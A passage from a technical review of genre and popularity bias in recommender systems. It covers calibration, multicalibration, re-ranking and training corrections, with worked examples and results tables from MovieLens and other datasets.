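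Something similar could have happened on MovieLens. If the people who watch most of the documentaries rate films of every genre harshly, their ratings would pull the documentary curve down further than other genres' curves, and documentaries would rank too low in everyone's lists. An analyst could check for this by subtracting each user's average error from that user's ratings before fitting the curves. Korevaar and colleagues did not do this, and it is unclear how much of the remaining gap harsh raters would explain.

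### Ties and films with several genres

The method may also have left gaps, although this is an untested inference. It makes all the scores on one step of the staircase equal, and Wüthrich and Ziegel prove that the expected number of steps falls as the outcomes become noisier. In their illustration with 100 data points, the curve had 46 levels, but only 13 when they made the noise ten times as large. A single person's star rating is a noisy measure of a film, so a genre's curve could easily have few, wide steps.

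A step can be right on average and still produce a gap. Suppose one step of the documentary curve combines 100 ratings that average 3.9, from films with lower original scores, and 100 that average 3.6, from films with higher original scores. All these films get a corrected score of 3.75. If the better-rated films make up three quarters of the documentaries in the matched pairs, the ratings of the matched documentaries average 3.825. If their partners' ratings average 3.75, the gap is 0.075, about the size of the gap that remained on MovieLens.

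Breaking such ties with the original scores is unlikely to help much, because isotonic regression merges films exactly where the original order did not hold in the fitted data.

Overlapping genres cause a different problem. If a film is both a musical and a comedy, the musical curve might give it 3.8 and the comedy curve 3.5. It can have only one final score, and a compromise of 3.65 would fit neither curve. Korevaar and colleagues don't say how they dealt with such films. A genre's gap can also widen because calibration has moved the scores of the films it is paired with, which might have happened to musicals and thrillers.

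### A fixed bonus for each genre

Since adding a constant to every documentary's score closed the gap better than calibration did, a service could add a bonus to scores in each under-valued genre and subtract a penalty in each over-valued one. This requires genre labels and past outcomes, but no retraining and no information about users. An analyst can try several sizes of bonus on past data and keep the one that brings the matched-pair gap closest to zero.

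The gap may change roughly in proportion to the bonus. In the earlier test, boosting and demoting documentaries by the same amount moved their gap by 0.272 and 0.229 stars, respectively. If other genres respond similarly, a genre with half the gap would need about half the bonus.

A constant bonus can't suit every user, however. In the synthetic example, a type 1 item with a score of 0.4 is as good for u users as a type 2 item with a score of 0.556, so the right bonus is 0.156. For v users the equivalent type 2 score is 0.508, so the right bonus is 0.108. A bonus between these values can close the overall gap, but it leaves type 1 items slightly too low for u users and slightly too high for v users. The right bonus also depends on the score. At a score of 0.1 it is only 0.036 for u users and 0.029 for v users, so a bonus that suits mid-range scores is too large for low ones.

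The arithmetic of a mean-filled SVD suggests that it scores good documentaries too low and poor ones too high. If so, adding a bonus to every documentary's score corrects the first error but makes the second worse.

Korevaar and colleagues changed one genre at a time. Setting bonuses for all genres at once would be harder, because a film with two genre labels would get both bonuses, and changing one genre's bonus would alter the comparisons for the others. The analyst would need to fit the bonuses jointly and then measure the gaps again. A service that displays predicted star ratings would also need two numbers for each film, a calibrated one to display and a boosted one to rank by.

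### LinkedIn's correction for equal opportunity

LinkedIn has used a more flexible transformation of the scores, which Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues (2020) describe in *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems*. The transformation aims to give items with a positive outcome the same distribution of scores in every group, a criterion called equal opportunity.

The system collects the past scores of each group's successful items. It then replaces a new item's score with the share of its own group's successful items that scored no higher. Suppose five documentaries that users liked had scores of 2.8, 3.0, 3.2, 3.4 and 3.6, and five thrillers that users liked had scores of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2. A documentary with 3.2 and a thriller with 3.8 both get 3/5 = 0.6, so they now tie. The system can convert these shares back to the original scale, and it can mix them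 with the original scores:

final score = α × (transformed score) + (1 − α) × (original score)

Clicks need an extra correction for an item's place in the list. If an item that would get a click in first place has only a 50 per cent chance of getting one in third place, each click in third place counts double. This assumes that attention falls off the same way for every item and user, and that nobody clicks on an item lower down that they would have ignored at the top.

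LinkedIn tested the method on its recommendations of people to connect with. It had less data on members who seldom used the site, and they risked being overlooked. With α at 0.99, these members received 5.72 per cent more invitations, and the number of accepted invitations rose by 4.85 per cent. Frequent members saw no significant change. A stricter version, which also equalises the scores of unsuccessful items by randomly changing some scores, raised invitations by 2.77 per cent and accepted invitations by 2.26 per cent.

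In a simulation by Nandy and colleagues, the click rate rose steadily as α increased. They present this as a counterexample to the belief that fairness always reduces performance. The counterexample is valid but easy to produce, because they had built a large, unearned scoring advantage for one group into the simulated data, and removing such an advantage should improve the ranking.

For film genres, the main drawback is that the transformation aims for equal opportunity rather than equal outcomes at equal scores, so it can create a matched-pair gap where there was none. Suppose the original scores are correct. Half of the thrillers have a 0.8 chance of being liked and the other half have a 0.4 chance, while half of the documentaries have a 0.6 chance and the other half have a 0.2 chance. The best items in each genre get a transformed score of 1 because no successful item in their genre scored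 higher. Documentaries with a 0.6 chance therefore tie with thrillers that have a 0.8 chance, which over-values these documentaries by 0.2 relative to those thrillers.

Recalibrating scores within each genre is a good way to give films that people would like the same chance of reaching them, whatever the genre, but a poor way to rank better films first.

### Calibrating the films people see

A calibration curve fitted to every film in a genre mostly reflects films that will never get near the top of anyone's list, so it can be inaccurate for the films that do. Sato (2024), in *Calibrating the Predictions for Top-N Recommendations*, tested this kind of problem on KuaiRec, a dataset in which 1,411 users saw all 3,327 items, so self-selection was not a problem. After ordinary calibration of a neural collaborative-filtering model, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 0.001 over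 all items, but by 0.070 over the top 20.

The overall figure looked good partly because most items had predictions between 0 and 0.1, where there is little room for large errors. In the middle of the range, the errors for the top 20 items and the remaining items also went in opposite directions and cancelled out.

Sato's remedy is to rank the items first, take each user's top 20, and fit separate curves for places 1 to 5, 6 to 10, 11 to 15 and 16 to 20. Within each group, higher places get more weight. With isotonic curves on MovieLens 1M, the average errors in the top 20, in stars, were:

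| Model | No calibration | One curve for all items | Separate curves by place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.098 | 0.036 | 0.017 |
| Item-based neighbourhood | 0.075 | 0.177 | 0.026 |

For the neighbourhood model, the usual calibration more than doubled the error in the part of the list that people see.

Sato's method corrects the scores but doesn't change the order of the films, so it can't close a genre gap by itself. An analyst could fit curves by genre as well as by position in the list, then sort the list again. Each curve would then have less data, and sorting again would move films between the groups used to fit the curves, which would need refitting.

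Live services have a further problem, because other parts of the system filter and re-rank items after the model has scored them. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, show that this can spoil calibrated scores. For items with about the same score,

average error after filtering = average error before + Cov(error, survival) / P(survival)

where error means outcome minus score. For example, say 100 items have a score of 0.6 and 60 of them are good. If a filter keeps 20 good ones and 20 bad ones, only half of the survivors are good, and the score of 0.6 is now 0.1 too high. A filter that uses only the score does no such damage. The damage comes from filters that use other information related to the outcome.

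At Microsoft Ads, Somani and colleagues measured how well scores predicted whether an ad was relevant to a search. The average error was between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points before filtering and about 8 points afterwards. Refitting a single isotonic curve on the ads that passed the filter cut the later error by 60 per cent in one region and 71 per cent in another. The corrected scores then changed which ads appeared, so the curve needs regular refitting.

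They used a single calibration curve for all ads and did not examine groups. But if a film service's filters treat documentaries differently from other films, the final list could have a new genre gap even if each genre's curve was correct when the model produced its scores.

Many services also rank by a weighted sum of several predictions. DiCiccio and colleagues warn that calibrating each prediction does not make the sum fair. Suppose a service adds the chance that a user finishes a film to the chance that the user likes it. It predicts a 0.5 chance of finishing for every documentary, but the true chance is 0.6 for the half with a 0.8 chance of being liked and 0.4 for the half with a 0.2 chance. Both predictions are calibrated. Yet the better half of the documentaries score 1.3 instead of 1.4, so they can rank below worse films. The service has to calibrate the combined score as well.

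### Calibrating for users and items together

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated within many possibly overlapping groups at once. For every group and every range of scores, the average of (outcome − score) must be close to zero. In a recommender, the groups can combine users and items, such as documentaries recommended to harsh raters.

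Correcting scores separately for each combination of user and item type solves the synthetic example if the system can tell the two kinds of user apart. At a score of 0.4, the four combinations get corrected scores of 0.60, 0.44, 0.36 and 0.28. Type 1 items then rank correctly for everyone, and no bonus is needed. But in the example, the system can't see which kind each user is. A real service would have to use stand-ins, such as how much a person watches and how generously they rate, and would correct only the errors that these reveal.

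Treating each user as a separate group would avoid the need for stand-ins, but a typical user has far too few ratings to fit a curve for each genre. The fairly active MovieLens users in Smucker and Chamani's study had a median of 102 ratings, which is fewer than six per genre if spread evenly over 18 genres.

Handling many groups also used to be slow. The running time of the 2017 algorithm grows in proportion to the number of groups, and 18 genres combined with 100 kinds of user make 1,800 groups. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) presents a method developed at Meta that does not need a list of groups. An engineer chooses features, such as a user's age or a film's genre, and the method trains decision trees on those features and the current score to predict where the score is wrong. It then corrects the scores and repeats the process, because correcting the scores for one group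 can make them less accurate for another. It stops when predictions on held-out data no longer improve.

On 11 public datasets, mostly from the US census, the method reduced a measure of the worst miscalibration in any group by an average of 56 per cent. A single isotonic curve reduced it by about 10 per cent. At Meta, the method significantly outperformed the existing calibration, a fitted S-shaped curve, for 24 of the 27 models tested live.

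On another Meta platform, recalibration reduced average calibration error for 86 per cent of models, but for the worst tenth the error rose by at least 7.6 per cent in one round of tests and at least 26 per cent in the next. Tax and colleagues examined some of the failures and traced most of those to engineers' mistakes, such as using training and test data from different populations. They also warn that the method can do harm when the data changes over time, as a film service's catalogue and audience do.

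The method currently handles only yes-or-no outcomes. For MovieLens, an analyst could use it to predict the chance of a rating of at least four stars, but the scores would not distinguish four-star films from five-star ones.

A recommender still has to sort multicalibrated scores into a ranking, and sorting can magnify tiny errors. If two films score 0.501 and 0.500, changing either score by 0.002 can swap them. In *Stability and Multigroup Fairness in Ranking with Uncertain Predictions*, Devic, Korolova and colleagues (2024) therefore study partly random rankings. The system draws an outcome for each item from its predicted probabilities and sorts by the results, breaking ties at random. A film with a 0.6 chance of being liked would rank above one with a 0.4 chance 60 per cent of the time, whereas ordinary sorting would always rank it higher.

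Devic and colleagues prove that such rankings preserve the group guarantees of multicalibrated predictions, and that small errors in the predictions change the ranking only slightly. But in this example, the film with the better prospects ranks lower 40 per cent of the time. They also prove that the ranking with the highest expected value can't offer comparable guarantees of stability and fairness.

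*Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025) applies the idea to the related problem of choosing the best set of pairings when the value of each pairing is only a prediction. Pairings chosen from multicalibrated predictions are about as good as those chosen after the best possible correction of the original predictions. Neither this work nor the work on random rankings covers film genres, and no study seems to have checked whether multicalibration closes the matched-pair gaps that remained on MovieLens.

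## Other corrections and what they cost

Recalibration and per-genre bonuses adjust a trained model's scores. Other corrections change the ratings the model learns from, the way it is trained or the finished list. Most are designed to give neglected items more places in the list or better recall, rather than more accurate scores. No published test of these corrections seems to compare items with equal scores, so any claim about their effect on under-valued genres is inferred from how they work.

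### Changing the ratings

A model that predicts star ratings learns from both how many ratings an item has and how high they are. Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*, found that high ratings were concentrated on popular items in all four datasets they examined, which gives those items an advantage on both counts.

To test the effect, they changed the highest ratings of the most popular items to the lowest rating before training, which left the number of ratings unchanged. As they extended the change from the top 1 per cent of items to the top 50 per cent, BiasedMF recommended more of the catalogue, but its precision and NDCG fell. They suggest that the fall may not matter, because the test data also favour popular items. But the experiment replaced real high ratings with false low ones, so the recommendations should get worse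 on any fair test.

Their practical correction is milder. It replaces each rating with its percentile among the ratings of the same item. For an item with n ratings, sorted from lowest to highest,

percentile of r = 100 × (last position of r) / (n + 1)

Two films have nine ratings each. The first film's are 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5, and the second's are 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 5.

| Stars | Percentile, first film | Percentile, second film |
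|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – |
| 2 | 40 | – |
| 3 | 60 | 10 |
| 4 | 70 | 30 |
| 5 | 90 | 90 |

The first film is the paper's example, although the paper lists the last 2 as fifth when it is fourth. A four-star rating counts for much less when most viewers give the film five, so a popular film gains less from a long run of high ratings.

Mansoury and colleagues left out BPR, which ignores how high ratings are, and tested six other models. Exposure became more even for every model on every dataset, except for ListRank, a factorisation model, on Yelp. On the book site Goodreads, four of the six models also became more accurate. On other datasets, accuracy sometimes fell. For WRMF on Google's business reviews, NDCG fell by 1.2 per cent and the share of the catalogue recommended to at least one user rose by 17 per cent. For the user-based neighbourhood model on MovieLens 1M, NDCG fell by 7.6 per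 cent and that share rose by 48 per cent. Mansoury and colleagues call the losses negligible, but 7.6 per cent is too large for that description.

They also combined percentiles with methods that re-rank a list of candidates to spread exposure. The table compares BiasedMF trained on percentiles with 20 candidates per user to BiasedMF trained on stars with 100, using the same re-ranking method for both.

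| Dataset | NDCG | Share of catalogue recommended | Equality of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodreads | +58% | +31% | +20% |
| MovieLens 1M | +80% | +36% | +84% |
| Google reviews | +208% | +7% | −12% |
| Yelp | +38% | +62% | +109% |

The gains in NDCG overstate the benefit of using percentiles. A shorter candidate list preserves accuracy whatever the training data, because the re-ranker can't choose replacements from as far down the ranking.

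Converting each film's ratings to percentiles addresses the complaint that some items get too few places in recommendation lists, but it may well make under-valuation worse because it removes most of the information about which films are better. If four people give one film 4, 4, 5 and 5 stars and another film 1, 1, 2 and 2, both sets of ratings become 40, 40, 80 and 80. Suppose documentaries average 3.9 stars and comedies 3.4. Percentiles preserve little of that difference, so a documentary and a comedy with the same predicted score could be half a star apart in actual ratings. The films that most need help are those with very few ratings, and Mansoury and colleagues acknowledge that the method is unstable for them.

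### Hiding the genre from the scores

Several corrections act during training, including the spectral penalty and the popularity-aware starting lengths described earlier. Zhu and colleagues designed one specifically for item groups. They train BPR against an adversary, a small neural network that predicts an item's group from its score alone. The training objective rewards BPR for ranking well and for making the adversary's predictions less accurate. If the adversary predicts no better than chance, the scores have the same distribution in every group.

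That is not enough to equalise places in the list, because users' scores can have different ranges. Suppose a model gives these scores:

| User | Documentary | Thriller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

Each film gets a 1, a 2 and a 3, so the adversary can't tell them apart. Yet the thriller ranks first for two of the three users. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a term that pushes every user's scores towards a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the example, each user's preferred film would then score +1 and the other −1. The thriller would have two high scores and the documentary one, which the adversary can detect. The full objective is

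Σ ( BPR loss + α × adversary's log-likelihood ) + β × distance of users' scores from the normal distribution

The adversary adjusts its weights to maximise its log-likelihood, and BPR adjusts the embeddings to minimise the whole sum. The adversary receives the scores of both chosen and unchosen items in the RSP version, but only those of chosen items in the REO version. The table gives changes relative to plain BPR for the top 15 places. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

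| Dataset | RSP | F1, RSP version | REO | F1, REO version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | −77% | −5.3% | −72% | +0.5% |
| Yelp | −66% | −4.3% | −61% | −1.9% |
| Amazon | −85% | −3.9% | −42% | −9.8% |

On MovieLens, evening out recall between genres did not lower F1. On Amazon, it lowered F1 by almost 10% and left most of the gap in place. Zhu and colleagues think the model was hard to train on Amazon because few customers bought from more than one product group. The published Amazon figures don't show whether the gap narrowed because recommendations got better for people who buy tools or worse for people who buy pet food.

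An adversary can detect any difference in the shape of two groups' score distributions, which gives it an advantage over a simpler penalty on the difference between their average scores. In a test with only groceries and tools, the penalty reduced the divergence between the groups' scores from 0.051 to 0.038, while the adversary reduced it to 0.008. But when Zhu and colleagues raised α, which sets the adversary's strength, too far on MovieLens, both fairness measures got worse again and accuracy kept falling.

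These methods work as intended for exposure and recall. But the RSP version is designed to give genres the same distribution of scores, which is the wrong goal for correcting under-valuation. In the MovieLens data, users rated 9.6 per cent of the science-fiction films they could have rated, but only 3.8 per cent of the horror films. If the scores had exactly the same distribution in both genres, a science-fiction film would on average be 5.8 percentage points more likely to be rated than a horror film with the same score. Fully equalising the distributions would therefore under-value science fiction, at least when the outcome is whether people choose a film. The REO version can also create gaps between equally scored items, for the same reason as LinkedIn's transformation.

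### Equalising the training losses

Prent and Mansoury (2024), in *Correcting Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems via Item Loss Equalization*, start from a different observation. When they trained BPR on MovieLens and Goodreads, the loss for popular items dropped within a few passes through the data, while the loss for obscure items was still high when training as a whole seemed to have finished. They divided items into the most popular 20 per cent, the least popular 20 per cent and the rest, and changed the training loss to

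L + λ × D( average loss of each group )

where L is the usual average loss and D measures how far apart the groups are, for example by their standard deviation.

Adding a penalty for the standard deviation of the groups' losses changes how much each group counts in training. Suppose popular items supply 60 per cent of the training examples and have an average loss of 0.2, the middle group supplies 39 per cent with a loss of 0.4, and obscure items supply 1 per cent with a loss of 0.6. Ordinary training gives a small improvement in the obscure group's loss a weight of 0.01. With the penalty multiplied by λ = 0.25, that weight rises to about 0.11, while the popular group's falls from 0.60 to 0.50.

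The table shows how this affected lists of ten items. Popularity mismatch measures how far the mix of popular, middling and obscure items in a user's recommendations diverges from the mix in their history.

| Dataset | NDCG | Popularity mismatch | Share of catalogue recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 0.269 → 0.226 | 0.121 → 0.067 | 42% → 49% |
| Goodreads | 0.133 → 0.103 | 0.297 → 0.104 | 13% → 15% |
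| Google reviews | 0.059 → 0.067 | 0.326 → 0.200 | 14% → 29% |

The standard-deviation version of the method lowered NDCG by 16 per cent on MovieLens and 22 per cent on Goodreads, but raised it by 14 per cent on Google reviews. Prent and Mansoury describe the loss of accuracy as negligible, which is wrong for this version. With a version that uses the mean absolute deviation, NDCG fell by 10 per cent on MovieLens and 6 per cent on Goodreads, and rose by 12 per cent on Google reviews. An older method, which adjusts the weight of each training example for the item's popularity, was more accurate than the standard-deviation version on MovieLens and Goodreads, but matched users' taste for popular items less closely.

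A third version uses the entropy, −Σ L(g) log L(g), which as printed does not measure inequality. Three equal losses of 0.5 give 1.04, while losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give 0.85, so the unequal set gets the better, lower score. This version still recommended the largest share of the MovieLens catalogue, 52 per cent, so something other than equalising losses must explain the result.

The groups could just as easily be genres. A lower BPR loss for documentaries means that the documentaries people chose rank further above the films they didn't choose, so the method most directly addresses the complaint about recall. It would not guarantee accurate scores. A genre can have a high loss because its fans are hard to predict, and giving it more weight might raise the scores of all its films, including those that nobody would like.

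### Matching the list to the user's history

Genre-proportion calibration leaves the model alone and changes only the list. Steck chooses the set of films I that maximises

(1 − λ) × (total score of I) − λ × Σ p(g) log( p(g) / q̃(g) )

The sum is the mismatch defined earlier between the user's history, p(g), and the list. λ sets the strength of the correction, and q̃(g) is 99 per cent of the genre's share of the list plus 1 per cent of p(g). A film with several genres is split equally among them.

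Trying every possible list would take far too long, so Steck builds the list greedily, adding the film that gives the best total at each step. For a closely related objective, this method is guaranteed to reach at least 63 per cent of the best possible value.

This example uses the same user as before, with 70 per cent romance and 30 per cent action. The candidate romance films score 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and so on, and the action films 0.70, 0.69, 0.68 and so on. With λ = 0.95, the divergence counts 19 times as much as the scores. The middle columns show the next film's score minus 19 times the divergence of the resulting list.

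| Place | If romance | If action | Film added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20.65 | −53.73 | Romance |
| 2 | −20.66 | −0.83 | Action |
| 3 | 0.84 | −4.51 | Romance |
| 4 | 0.76 | −0.84 | Romance |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.29 | Romance |
| 6 | −0.15 | 0.64 | Action |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.03 | Romance |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.45 | Romance |
| 9 | 0.54 | 0.63 | Action |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.27 | Romance |

The calibrated list has seven romance films and three action films, with a total score of 8.16. Ranking by score alone would have given ten romance films with a total score of 8.55. Calibration also puts an action film with a score of 0.70 in second place, above a romance film with 0.89.

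Steck tested the method on MovieLens 20M with a 50-dimensional factorisation model, counting ratings of four stars or more as plays.

| λ | Recall, top 10 | Mismatch, top 10 | Recall, top 50 | Mismatch, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 | 0.464 | 0.185 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 | 0.464 | 0.141 |
| 0.9 | 0.146 | 0.084 | 0.460 | 0.061 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.417 | 0.009 |

A moderate correction (λ = 0.5) reduces the mismatch in the top ten by 60 per cent and recall by 5 per cent. At λ = 0.99, the value Steck used in most of the experiments, recall in the top ten falls by more than half. In a list of 50, the same setting reduces recall by only a tenth, because the longer list has room for a user's smaller interests.

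Among the tenth of users whose lists least matched their histories, documentaries made up about 3 per cent of plays but were almost absent from the original top 50. Musicals and westerns were also scarce, while action, adventure, crime, mystery and science fiction were mostly over-represented. Calibration brought the shares of all these genres much closer to those in users' histories.

*The Connection Between Popularity Bias, Calibration, and Fairness in Recommendation* (Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues, 2020) explains why these genres gain. Comedy is the most common genre in the MovieLens 1M ratings, but the models tested did not amplify it, because many of its ratings are spread over a large number of ordinary films. The models did amplify action, thriller, science fiction and adventure, where a few extremely popular films, such as *Star Wars*, *Jurassic Park* and *The Matrix*, can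 raise a whole genre's share of recommendations.

Sacilotti, Souza and Manzato point out in *Counteracting Popularity-Bias and Improving Diversity* that methods based only on genres still suffer from popularity bias. For example, the places that calibration reserves for documentaries can all go to the best-known documentaries. In *Understanding Distribution Structure on Calibrated Recommendation Systems*, Corrêa da Silva, Boaventura and colleagues (2025) describe one solution, re-ranking twice, first to match the user's taste for popularity and then to match the genres.

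Calibration addresses each genre's exposure separately for each user. It can't detect an under-valued genre because it doesn't take into account how much people enjoyed the films. If documentaries are 3 per cent of someone's history, they get about 3 per cent of the recommendations, even if that person would rate them above everything else on the list. When past recommendations hid documentaries, the history reflects that bias, and calibration preserves it. Steck suggests mixing in some genres from outside the user's history, which would help, but only by a fixed amount.

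It is also unclear how much users would notice. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach found that 88 per cent of the papers they reviewed relied on recorded data alone, and only one reported a live test. That test calibrated for popularity, not genre, and promoted less popular items without reducing the click rate. Their survey also describes a study of 500 people by Alves and colleagues, in which calibration led participants to choose lesser-known and low-budget films without making the recommendations seem worse. But participants only noticed that the lists were fairer when the system told them so.

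The survey lists other open problems. Researchers have no standard way to choose λ or the number of candidates, and they usually report averages, which can hide users whose lists got worse. The loss of accuracy may not be inevitable, though. Corrêa da Silva, Boaventura and colleagues note later work that used star ratings, not just a record of what users watched, and found that calibration increased precision.

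### Is popularity a sign of quality?

All these corrections face the objection that popular films may be popular because they are good. If so, recommending them less often gives people worse films for the sake of an even distribution. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Popularity Bias Is Not Always Evil*, offer some evidence for this objection. They sorted items into 30 bands by popularity and found that the more popular bands had higher average ratings in many of their datasets.

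The relationship is much weaker for individual items. Zhao and colleagues compared items' rankings by popularity and by average rating, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.04 for films on Douban, −0.06 for CDs on Amazon and −0.03 on the review site Ciao. Leaving ties aside, the more popular of two Douban films had the higher average rating only about 52 per cent of the time. This is consistent with the result for the bands, which cover equal ranges of popularity, so nearly all items fall into the lowest few and a handful of hits make up the rest. Hits tend to be good, but among ordinary films popularity is almost unrelated to quality. Noise also weakens the measured relationship, since an average of a few ratings is unreliable.

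The usual reply to the objection is that people conform, watching what others are watching whether or not it suits them. Zhao and colleagues found that many items received lower ratings when they were more popular. Conformity could explain this, but so could a surge of publicity that brought in viewers with different tastes.

They built a model, TIDE, that tries to separate the two. It predicts a click from

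tanh( quality + conformity ) × taste

Quality is a fixed number for each item. Conformity is the sum of the item's past clicks, with recent ones counting more. After training, the model can rank items with the conformity part set to zero. Zhao and colleagues tested how well different versions of the model picked out the items each user rated highly from all the items that user had rated. The table gives the precision of each version's top three items.

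| Parts used in ranking | Douban films | Amazon CDs | Ciao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste only | 0.393 | 0.695 | 0.562 |
| Taste, quality and conformity | 0.392 | 0.706 | 0.546 |
| Taste and quality | 0.465 | 0.718 | 0.587 |

Keeping only the lasting part of the popularity signal worked better than removing the whole signal or keeping all of it. But the separation between the lasting part and the rest was far from clean. The learned quality scores matched the ranking of items by average rating only slightly better than raw popularity did, with a tau of 0.13 on Douban.

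The value of using popularity also depends on what a service wants to predict, because popularity is a better guide to what people will choose than to what they will like. Zhao and colleagues tested an earlier model with and without a forecast of each item's popularity. The forecast improved predictions of what people would click on all three datasets. When the task was to predict what people would rate highly, the precision of the top three recommendations rose slightly on Amazon, fell slightly on Douban and fell from 0.585 to 0.528 on Ciao.

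Quality doesn't justify every advantage that popular films have. Klimashevskaia and colleagues cite a definition that counts a system as biased only if it recommends popular items more than their popularity warrants. Abdollahpouri and colleagues add that some users are less interested in popular items than others.

The objection that popular films are better is strong against corrections that equalise exposure, especially the percentile method, which removes the average ratings that would show which films are good. It is weak against correcting under-valued genres, because if popular films are better, people should rate them higher, and comparing films with equal scores accounts for this. Quality, as viewers judged it, therefore does not explain why the model that Korevaar and colleagues tested over-valued action, adventure and comedy.
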